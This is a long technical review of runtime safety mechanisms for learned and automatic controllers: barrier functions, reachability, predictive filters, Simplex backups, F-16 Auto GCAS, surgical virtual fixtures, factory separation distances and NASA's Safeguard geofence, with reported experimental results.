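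For the cart, a valid plan is to follow the learned command for one step and then brake to a standstill before the wall. If the horizon N is five steps of 0.1 seconds, the plan covers half a second. The cart can stop in that time only if it is moving at 1 m/s or less, so the filter would keep it slow even with the wall 100 m away. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s, accelerating for one step and then braking to a stop takes 1.15 seconds, so the horizon must be at least 12 steps.

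Sometimes the search finds no valid plan, for example because a gust has pushed the machine off course. The filter can then follow the rest of the last valid plan. Alternatively, engineers can let the plan exceed the limits at a high penalty, so that the search always has a solution. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the machine may then not return to the safe set, which means the limit is no longer hard.

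### Comparing the methods

| | Control barrier function | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must know | A model and a valid function h | A model and limits on the disturbances | A model and a terminal set |
| Computing cost | Low during operation, but finding h can be difficult | Low during operation, but very high beforehand and exponential in the number of state variables | High at every step, but feasible for machines with many state variables |
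| Caution | Depends on h and α, often more than necessary | The least, because it finds the largest safe set | Falls as the horizon gets longer |
| Guarantee | Holds if some available command satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set and the filter runs often enough | Holds for every disturbance in the model, apart from grid errors | Holds if there is a valid plan at the start and the predictions are right |

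Wabersich and colleagues tried all three methods on a simulated pendulum that stands upright on a motor. For six seconds, the incoming commands were full torque in alternating directions, which would have pushed the pendulum past its limits, but every filter kept it within them. The barrier function gave smooth commands, but its safe set was notably smaller than the one from reachability, which took about a minute to calculate on a laptop. The predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps changed the incoming commands least, and with only 2 steps it changed them most. Predictive filtering needed far more computing during operation than the other methods. All the filters used a perfect model, so the comparison did not test how they cope with a wrong one.

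Researchers also combine the methods. A value function from reachability can serve as a barrier, and a barrier can define the terminal set of a predictive filter. Combining methods seems the most promising direction, since their weaknesses, listed in the table, mostly do not overlap.

Any of these filters can make a machine worse at its task. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), a four-rotor drone with an unfiltered controller deviated from its planned path by about 5 cm on average, but flew 1.59 m into the zone around an obstacle. With a barrier filter, the drone stayed out of the zone, but its average deviation rose to 91 cm. The planned path led through the zone, so any safe flight had to leave that path.

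### Barriers that come from training

The cart's barrier comes from the physics of braking, and anyone can check the derivation. Nobody knows a formula for the barrier of a robot that has many joints or works from camera images, so researchers train a neural network to output h or V. The filter works as before, but the proof no longer applies, because the proof requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the safe set, and training only makes it hold for most of the training examples. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters based on learned value functions come with no guarantees.

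One remedy is to verify the network after training by having a solver search the whole safe set for a state where the condition fails. If there is none, the learned function is as good as a derived one. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most such methods assume that the engineers know exactly how the machine moves. Most also rely on solvers whose computation grows exponentially, so they work poorly on deep networks. Verifying the learned controller itself is hard for much the same reason, although a barrier network may be a lot smaller.

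He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Safety*, instead accept that the network will contain errors. They derive how those errors weaken the guarantee and compensate by training with stricter limits than the real ones. The guarantee therefore depends on how well engineers can bound the error. The network judges a state and a command together and learns only from recorded examples of what happened next, so the filter needs no model of the machine. They tested the filter only in simulations of vehicle control.

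Measuring the error on recorded data is not enough for such a bound. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects its own earlier versions, which reported that a filter with a learned model balanced a pole on a cart without any violations. The corrected evaluation found violations on about 14% of steps. The filter's safety margin for model errors was based on data from one controller. Further training changed the controller, and the machine then reached states where the model was less accurate. The same margin covered between 0.3% and 95% of the errors, depending on the controller. This undermines a main attraction of hard constraints, which is that developers can retrain the controller without repeating the safety work.

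Learned filters can also be too strict. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot controlled from camera images spilled the contents of a bag when it ran without a filter. A learned filter that switched to a safe controller prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

Hsu and colleagues describe a safety filter that uses a trained network without relying on it for safety. The network only suggests an emergency manoeuvre. Before the machine carries out a command from the main controller, conventional code calculates every position it could reach by following the command and then the manoeuvre, under all disturbances in the model. If any of these positions is unsafe, the filter rejects the command. An error in the network therefore leads to unnecessary interventions instead of a crash. The filter is somewhat more cautious as a result, because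 the calculation has to allow for the worst case.

### Experiments on real machines

*LBA-CBF* (2026) tested barrier filters on a palm-sized drone next to an obstacle. In one experiment a fan pushed the hovering drone towards the obstacle, and in another the drone carried a weight swinging from a rope. An ordinary barrier filter violated its limit with the weight attached. The paper's filter kept the drone safe, even when the experimenters cut the rope in flight. It stored 250,000 candidate forces in memory and used the drone's recent movements to infer which were acting on it. The ordinary filter's failure shows how a valid barrier stops working when the model omits a force.

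*ORN-CBF* (2025) put a learned barrier on a small ground robot, which ran the filter 200 times a second on its own computer. The experimenters ran each method ten times among randomly placed obstacles, and the learned filters did significantly better than the other methods. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero because of sensor noise and model errors, but a buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. Ten runs are too few to estimate risk precisely, since even ten without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of about one in four.

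The most demanding test used a full-size electric car. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) describe the car with eight state variables in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. That is too many for a grid, so they trained a network to approximate V. Its inputs include the shape of the track ahead and the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip. At each step, the filter compared 129 possible commands and chose the one closest to the driver's command among those that did not lower V too quickly. This limit on how quickly V can fall is a barrier condition in discrete steps.

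A professional driver then tried to steer the car out of a marked corridor on a dry test course, at speeds up to 20.8 m/s (75 km/h) and with accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car stayed in the corridor in every session. In a second experiment, a conventional racing controller drove timed laps. On an oval course, laps averaged 18.08 seconds with a network that had never trained on that course, and 17.85 and 18.43 seconds with two that had. Neither experiment involved a learned driving controller, but a driver trying to leave the corridor is arguably a harder test.

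Sahin and colleagues call their filter uncertified. Its safety property covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without violating it. The filter also needs an accurate friction value. In simulation, where the true value was 0.92, errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm. The car left the corridor in 40% of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too low, in 43% when it was 0.20 too high, and in roughly 90% when it was off by 0.30. On the real car, they tried only assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, all within the range that had been safe in simulation.

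Surprisingly, assuming too little grip also caused failures. With the cart's rule, engineers who are unsure about the brakes can enter a low value for B, and the cart keeps a greater distance. A low grip estimate is not a safe default for the learned filter, because its overly cautious commands could themselves take the car out of the corridor.

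## When should control pass to a simpler backup?

A filter corrects the learned controller's commands one at a time. Engineers can instead hand the whole machine to a second, simpler controller until the danger has passed. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to upgrade control software safely on running machines, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

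- The learned controller runs the machine in normal operation. Nobody has to verify it, and a human pilot or complicated conventional software could take its place.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. Its only job is to keep the machine safe, so it may be slow or abandon the task.
- The decision module, a runtime monitor with a switch, selects one of the two controllers at each step.

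### The switching rule

The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe. The cart's backup brakes fully, so its region contains every state with d ≥ v²/(2B), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and B is the deceleration under full braking.

The decision module cannot wait until the cart reaches the edge of this region, because each command stays in force for a whole control interval T. It therefore applies the braking rule to the learned command, an acceleration a. The module passes the command on only if the distance that remains after one interval is enough for the backup to stop the cart:

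d − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B)

Switching to a backup is a blunter method than filtering. In the earlier example, the cart was moving at 2 m/s, 1.25 m from the wall, and a filter reduced a command of 1 m/s² to 0.47 m/s². The decision module rejects the same command and switches to full braking, because the command would leave the cart 1.045 m from the wall when it needs 1.10 m to stop.

For any machine, let R be the recoverable region and F(x, u) the state that command u leads to from state x after one interval. The rule is to pass u on if F(x, u) is in R and to use the backup otherwise. A machine that starts in R then never leaves it, because accepted commands lead to states in R and the backup, by definition, keeps the machine in R.

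If the model includes disturbances, the module has to check every state that could follow. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also describes a method that needs less computation. Engineers shrink R by the greatest distance the machine can move in one interval, and the module switches to the backup whenever the current state is outside the smaller region.

Engineers can calculate R in advance, or the module can simulate the backup at every step. Hobbs and colleagues describe simulation for machines too complex for engineers to derive a formula for R. As with a predictive filter, the simulated manoeuvre must stay within all limits and end in a terminal set, which for an aeroplane can be a safe circling path. The prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

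Verifying the backup is hard, even though the design is simple. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many studies for assuming a verified backup and a correct switching rule without showing how to get them. Verification tools also tend to find only part of the region from which the backup can recover, which leads to needless switches. The method from Maderbacher and colleagues enlarges the known region during operation. After a switch, the software tries to prove that the backup could have recovered from the state the rejected command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, the module accepts such commands in future. If it fails, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region and adds it to the backup.

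### When control may return

Phan and colleagues note that in the original Simplex designs, the learned controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. At the other extreme, an unlatched design hands back control as soon as the switching rule allows. The learned controller may then repeat the command that caused the switch, so control can pass back and forth many times. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this chatter can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

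The condition for returning control to the learned controller affects how much that controller is used. It does not affect safety, provided the switching rule would also accept the learned controller's command at that moment. Phan and colleagues propose simulating the learned controller for several steps and returning control only if none of them would trigger a switch. Alternatively, engineers can require a greater distance from obstacles for returning control than for switching to the backup. For a small wheeled robot at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, Phan and colleagues' backup takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away at the next step, and returns control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.40 m is the distance the robot covers in five steps at top speed.

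A third option is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time, called the dwell time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used one for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. Their backup was a conventional path-following program limited to 0.5 m/s. They ran nearly 1.2 million simulations of the backup, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path and took at most 12.45 seconds to settle on it, so they used 12.45 seconds as the dwell time.

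They then tested the complete system in simulation, on a track with sharp corners:

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Simplex with the learned controller | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Simplex with an undertrained controller | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept the robot within the limit, but on this track it was hardly faster than the backup alone. On a gently curving track, where the learned controller stayed within the limit on its own, Simplex was about 9% faster than the backup. The learned controller is therefore worth having only if it seldom triggers a switch. The 0.936 m in the last row is well above the 0.681 m from the earlier simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that their analysis had not covered. A million simulations did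 not include the worst case, so a recoverable region based on simulation is not a proof.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after a switch

The Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues trains the learned controller further while the backup is in control. The network keeps producing commands, but they no longer reach the actuators. A simulation predicts the state each command would have led to one step later. Training then penalizes commands that would have triggered a switch to the backup and rewards useful progress.

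The trusted part consists of the backup, the decision module, the model, the sensors and the actuators. It does not include the network or the retraining software, because the switching rule applies in the same way after the network is retrained.

Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. They then ran the original and retrained networks without a backup from the same 1,000 starting positions, and stopped a run when the network proposed an unrecoverable command. Stopped runs fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Extending the ordinary training by three million samples helped less. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, however, so the results are weak evidence of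 how the network would perform in new surroundings.

The second case was a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The backup switches the pump off but cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the decision module must switch before an overdose, while blood sugar may still look normal. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs without the backup, the original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in every run and the retrained network in none. The safety property covered only low blood sugar, but a pump that stays off can let blood sugar rise too high.

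Another of their experiments complicates the advice for shields, which is to credit the action the machine actually carried out. They trained some networks to balance a pendulum using only the safe replacement actions, and trained others on their own unsafe proposals, with a penalty. In 1,000 test runs without a backup, the first group proposed an unrecoverable action every time and the second group never did. A network trained only on corrected actions gets no signal that its own proposals were dangerous, so it may keep depending on the correction.

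Simulating every rejected command takes computing time and requires a model of the machine. For this reason, a later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), favors retraining the learned controller on the backup's actions.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of proving the backup

For some machines, nobody can verify a backup that is good enough to be useful. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore drop the proof of the backup and check its output during operation. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) At each step:

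1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The backup adds further commands to make a complete plan, for example to carry out the proposed command and then brake to a stop.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely by repeating the last command.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one. If not, it keeps the old plan.
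5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

The machine always has a checked plan to follow, so a wrong or missing output from either controller cannot make it unsafe. The argument is similar to the one for predictive filters, but here the plan may come from any software, including a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the system never overrides a learned controller whose commands are all recoverable, provided that the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the module accepts every safe plan.

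The trusted part now includes the checking code, the model, the stored plan and an initial plan that is safe from the starting state. The module must also deliver a command on time, even if a check is unfinished. Mehmood and colleagues suggest limiting the time for each check and running the two unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that they can't crash the computer that runs the module.

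In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived without a collision. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. Checking a plan for seven robots, with an allowance for sensor errors or disturbances, took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

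In the other case study, simulated F-16 aircraft started around a circle and flew towards each other. The main controller steered them straight across, and the backup used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet (53 m) of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the 1,500-foot minimum. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. With four aircraft, both approaches were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours.

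These margins are very thin, and the aircraft simulations did not account for wind or model errors. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so in the two seconds between decisions, a single laptop could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft. If the checks take too long, the aircraft keep following the stored plan, which is safe but may delay their mission.

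### The F-16's automatic recovery system

The best field evidence for a backup controller comes from F-16s, whose Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

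Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers ranked "do no harm" first among the system's requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. They feared that pilots would switch off a system that intervened needlessly, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that an intervention would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery, if started then, would just scrape the ground.

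The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. These exceptions made the system acceptable to pilots, but each leaves situations where the aircraft can still crash.

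The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, and Lockheed Martin still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as future plans, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths.

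The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026). In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract for a similar system on its F-16s.

Auto GCAS overrides human pilots, so it shows what a simple backup can do but not how learned controllers behave. Pilots try to avoid the ground themselves and need rescuing only rarely, such as when they are unconscious or distracted. A learned controller might approach the boundary far more often, and in situations its developers never tested.

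### Verified switching and ASTM F3269

NASA researchers have proved the switching logic itself with a theorem prover. The proof by Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, covers any main controller that meets stated limits, such as a maximum speed. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems.) Engineers who want to apply it to a particular drone have to prove three things:

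1. The drone starts in a safe state, and either the switching rule permits the main controller or the backup can take over safely.
2. While the main controller flies, the drone stays safe, and whenever the rule calls for a switch, the drone is in a state that the backup can handle.
3. From any such state, the backup keeps the drone safe for as long as it flies.

If the backup returns control automatically, designers must also prove that it does so only where the switching rule permits the main controller to operate.

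The proof allows for a delay of up to τ seconds between checks. In one example, two drones fly towards each other, each at a speed of up to V, and the backup moves one of them sideways with acceleration A. Moving aside by the required separation D takes √(2D/A) seconds. The main controller may therefore fly only while the distance between the drones is greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 20 m, V = 10 m/s, A = 2.5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, this distance is 110 m. Control returns to the main controller once the other drone has passed and is more than 20 m behind. Slagel and colleagues also prove that the backup can bring the drone to a state where the main controller may resume, but they don't prove that it always does.

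ASTM F3269 is a standard for such designs in unmanned aircraft. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the first edition follows the Simplex architecture. Developers should thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the decision logic, because existing certification methods cannot cover the main controller. A second edition also allows filters that work without switching controllers.

The standard allows several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Developers can verify each backup separately, but the decision module must then choose between them when two dangers arise at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This design might pull a drone up to avoid the ground and send it into a no-fly zone. A single backup that accounts for all the boundaries could find a manoeuvre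 that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

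## How are robots and drones confined to fixed zones and paths?

Many safety properties concern only location. A surgical cutter must stay inside the bone the surgeon wants to remove, a robot arm must stop before it reaches a person, and a drone must keep out of restricted airspace. Most of the evidence on such limits comes from machines guided by surgeons' hands, fixed programs or conventional autopilots, rather than learned controllers. The constraint code compares a measured position with a boundary, and it can make the same comparison when a learned controller produces the movement.

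### Virtual fixtures in surgery

A virtual fixture, also called an active constraint, is a software boundary or path that limits where a robot-held tool can move. In bone surgery, the surgeon usually steers the tool by hand, and the robot resists movements that the boundary forbids. A typical operation has four steps:

1. The surgeon uses a scan of the bone to plan the position of the implant, which determines how much bone to remove.
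2. In the operating room, the surgeon identifies landmarks on the exposed bone, and software matches them to the scan. This step is called registration.
3. Sensors in the robot's joints measure where the tool is, and an optical tracker follows markers to detect movements of the bone.
4. When the tool reaches the boundary, the motors push back against the surgeon's hand, or the cutter stops.

The boundary can enclose a region that the tool may not leave or one that it may not enter. The software can guide a tool along a path by treating the path as a very narrow permitted region. It pushes the tool back towards the nearest point on the path but lets the tool move freely along the path.

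Imperial College London pioneered the method for bone surgery with a robot called Acrobot, according to the university's own page, *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery*. Bone is unusually easy to work with, according to the same page, because it is rigid. Soft tissue shifts and deforms during an operation, so the boundary has to move with it.

A randomised trial, *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, compared Acrobot with conventional surgery in 27 patients who needed a partial knee replacement, one of them in both knees. On CT scans, the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, seen from the front, was within 2° of the plan in every knee in the Acrobot group, but in only 40% of the others. The operations with Acrobot took longer.

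*Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* (2024), also from Imperial College, describes two commercial systems. MAKO is a large robot arm that pushes back at the boundary, while NAVIO is a handheld cutter that slows or stops its burr instead. In a study on cadaver knees, cuts at the front and back of the thigh bone were off by 0.4° and 0.5° with MAKO, and by 4.7° and 2.3° by hand. Separate cadaver studies of NAVIO found average errors of 2.0° for total and 1.23° for partial knee replacements. These figures come from different experiments, so they do not show which system is better.

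A fixture can make the cut follow the plan but cannot improve the plan, and a more accurate cut does not necessarily help the patient for long. Blyth, Anthony and colleagues (2017), in *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty*, found better early pain scores with a robotic arm but no difference after a year.

### How firmly the boundary resists

The 2024 Imperial paper tested the Signature Robot, a successor to Acrobot that weighs 1.9 kg. When the tool leaves a permitted region, the motors push it back with the force

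F = k·d + c·v

Here d is the distance beyond the boundary and v is the tool's speed. The second term resists fast movement. The stiffness k was between 2.0 and 2.5 newtons per millimetre, depending on the direction, so a surgeon who pushes steadily with 10 N, roughly the weight of one kilogram, can hold the tool 4 to 5 mm outside the region. A fixture like this strongly discourages leaving the region but is not a hard constraint, because the designers wanted surgeons to be able to override the robot.

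The robot starts to push back before the tool reaches a forbidden region. The reported forces fit F = 100/d², in newtons, where d is the remaining distance in millimetres. This gives 5.9 N at 4.1 mm and 59 N at 1.3 mm, where the software stops increasing the force. The operator tried to enter a forbidden region in ten tests and never succeeded. But the operator used only normal effort, and in the one test with published forces, the robot never pushed harder than 5.9 N. The tests therefore do not show that the robot could stop a determined push.

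Four volunteers also used the robot to cut a 15 mm wide cylinder out of plastic bone. Without assistance, 63.5% of the material they removed came from inside the cylinder. When the robot pushed back and a screen turned red at the boundary, the share rose to 95.7%. The volunteers had never used the robot before, and real bone requires more force.

A person moved the tool in all these experiments, so none measured how well a fixture restrains a learned controller. A person feels the resistance and eases off, but a controller trained without the fixture might keep pushing. However, a robot that moves by itself does not need to push back against anyone, because a safety filter can correct its commands.

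### A boundary drawn with the help of a neural network

The 2024 paper does use a neural network, but to set the boundary and not to move the tool. The aim was to let a surgeon draw a boundary during the operation, without a scan:

1. The operator traces an outline in the air with an ordinary scalpel.
2. The network estimates the scalpel's position and orientation from a single camera's images, 4.5 times a second.
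3. The software keeps an estimate only if an optical tracker agrees with it to within 9 mm and 5°.
4. The software closes the outline, fits a plane through it and extends the shape by 50 mm on either side of the plane.
5. The robot enforces the resulting volume as a permitted or forbidden region.

In the experiment, only 54.7% of the network's estimates passed the optical tracker's check in step 3. Without the tracker, the errors it rejected would have gone into the boundary, although the paper presents the method as a way to do without optical tracking.

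In ten tests of the permitted region, when the tool left the region, it went an average of 2.70 mm past the boundary. That distance is measured from the outline the software recorded, which could itself be up to 9 mm from the scalpel's actual path. The two errors can add up, and the total matters to a surgeon. An operator familiar with the system ran all ten tests next to an artificial knee, without cutting anything.

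### Protective distances in factories

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished installation, including the tool, workpiece and program. Part 2 does not apply to medical or airborne uses. The new edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that share their workspace with people. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be verified as safe to work beside.

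A limit is safety-rated if the sensors, electronics and software that enforce it meet a stated level of reliability. The usual scale runs from performance level a to e. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The old edition often required level d for everything, according to the sensor manufacturer SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*. The new edition sets a level for each function according to its risk. One such function is safe position limitation, which keeps the arm inside a programmed zone. Very weak robots, which form a new class, usually need only level b, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

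The simplest way to protect people without a fence is to stop the robot when somebody enters a fixed zone around it. The zone must be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Germany's statutory accident insurers work through an example in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), with a camera or laser scanner above the robot:

S = K·T + D + Z + d = 1,600 mm/s × 0.3 s + 388 mm + 50 mm + 55 mm = 973 mm

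S is the distance from the edge of the zone to the area the robot can reach. K is a standard walking speed, and T is the time from detection until the robot stops. D is the distance a forearm and hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them. Z is the sensor's position error, and d is the size of the smallest object the sensor detects reliably.

S depends on the sensor's resolution. If the smallest object the sensor can detect is 70 mm wide instead of 55 mm, it may miss an arm. D must then cover the length of an outstretched arm (850 mm), and S grows to 1,450 mm.

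A fixed zone stops the robot even when it is moving slowly or away from the person. Speed and separation monitoring instead compares the actual distance between robot and person with a required distance, which the software can recalculate as their speeds change. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

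S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r are the position errors for the person and the robot.

In their example, the robot moves at 2.5 m/s and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Their result implies that the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop. In that second, the person covers 1.6 m, while the robot moves 1.25 m before braking and 0.07 m while braking, for a total of 2.92 m. The 0.07 m, calculated from the robot's data sheet, looks too small, because a robot that slows evenly from 2.5 m/s over half a second travels 0.625 m. That would bring the total to about 3.5 m. The example also leaves out C and both position errors, so a real installation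 would need more space.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping S_h when a thermal camera indicates that the approaching object is a vehicle, not a person. This would let the robot keep working at full speed as driverless carts pass. But their wide-angle camera could not distinguish a person from an empty room beyond 2 m. At those distances, the software would treat someone walking towards the robot as a machine and reduce the required distance.

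### Limits on force, and networks that look for people

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild enough not to injure anyone. The force and pressure limits vary by body part. In ISO 10218-2, the annex with the separation distance is normative (part of the requirements), while the annex with the contact limits is informative (guidance).

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, combined this method with separation monitoring. Their robot arm moved fast while people were far enough away and otherwise slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within the limits. To find that speed, they ran the arm into a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds. They used neural networks to locate people, or individual body parts, in images from a depth camera.

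The robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. With the best network, it finished more than 15% faster than with a conventional laser scanner and up to 35% faster than when it always moved at the lowest safe speed.

For people less than 4 m from the camera, the networks that located body parts were accurate to about 15 cm in depth. Beyond 5 m, errors could exceed half a metre. A larger Z_d can make up for an inaccurate position, but not for a person the software misses. One of the networks failed to detect people in certain poses. Bricher and Müller tested only one person on one task and stress that their system is not a certified safety system.

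The robot's movements were preprogrammed, so this was not a test of a learned controller either. Separation monitoring should work equally well with one, because it limits the robot's speed whatever the program commands. Force limits are harder to transfer because, as Bricher and Müller point out, collision force depends on the tool and the arm's pose. A learned controller may move the arm into poses for which nobody has measured that force, so engineers would have to test the worst pose it can reach or restrict its poses.

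### Geofences for drones

A geofence is a geographic boundary that software prevents a vehicle or drone from crossing. Many commercial drones have one, but the software usually runs on the same processor as the autopilot and relies on the same satellite positioning. If either fails, both the geofence and the autopilot can fail. In 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned military helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

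NASA's Safeguard is a separate device that works independently of the autopilot. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe how it represents each boundary as a polygon on the map with a minimum and a maximum altitude. A flight has one stay-in region, which can contain any number of stay-out regions. The polygons can have any shape, as long as they are closed and their edges do not cross.

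Safeguard uses two methods to check whether the drone is inside a polygon. Ray casting draws a straight line from the drone and counts how many edges it crosses, and an odd number means the drone is inside. The winding number method counts how many times the polygon's outline goes around the drone, and a count of zero means the drone is outside.

Each polygon's edge is called the hard boundary, and the software calculates two more boundaries on its safe side. The terminate boundary is a distance ε from the edge, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary is ρε from the edge, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator chooses. Both move farther from the edge as the drone speeds up.

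A drone that loses power at a height of 30 m takes about 2.5 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. At 8 m/s it travels about 20 m in that time, so with ρ = 1.5 the warning comes 30 m from the edge. At 2 m/s, ε is only about 5 m. This estimate ignores wind, which could carry a slow drone considerably further. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues had not yet built in a margin for wind, but they were considering one based on the highest wind speeds in the forecast, along with a ban on take-off in stronger winds.

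At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats the drone as out of control and uses a separate connection to end the flight. Depending on what is below, it can cut the power, open a parachute or force a landing.

Young and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify the algorithms that detect and predict boundary violations, and in doing so found awkward polygon shapes that the software had to handle. They then flight-tested Safeguard. In the first set of flights, the drone crossed a boundary repeatedly while Safeguard only recorded its signals, with no false alarms or missed detections. In the second, the drone flew at 8 m/s towards a stay-out region above a road junction and turned back at the warning boundary three times. When the researchers simulated an autopilot that ignored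 the warning, Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the region.

The simulated failure is the closest these experiments come to a misbehaving learned controller, and Safeguard did not rely on the autopilot. But the proof does not cover the distance ε, which depends on how a particular drone falls. The reported flight tests did not check it either, because the drone landed under power to avoid damage. Young and colleagues list a better estimate of ε as future work.

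Cutting the power or forcing an immediate landing is a poor option for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2021) presents a verified geofence for AI-controlled vehicles of this kind. Its algorithm predicts boundary violations and selects a manoeuvre that keeps the vehicle inside.

### Who controls the boundary

| | Surgery | Factories | Drones (Safeguard) |
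|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary | The surgeon, in the plan or by tracing an outline | The company that installs the robot, using the standard's formulas | The operator or an air traffic service |
| Who may change it | The surgeon, in some systems even during the operation | The same company, which should then verify the settings again | The operator or the service, but only before take-off |
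| What the system measures | The tool's position relative to the bone | The positions and speeds of people and robot, or the force of contact | The drone's position, altitude and speed |
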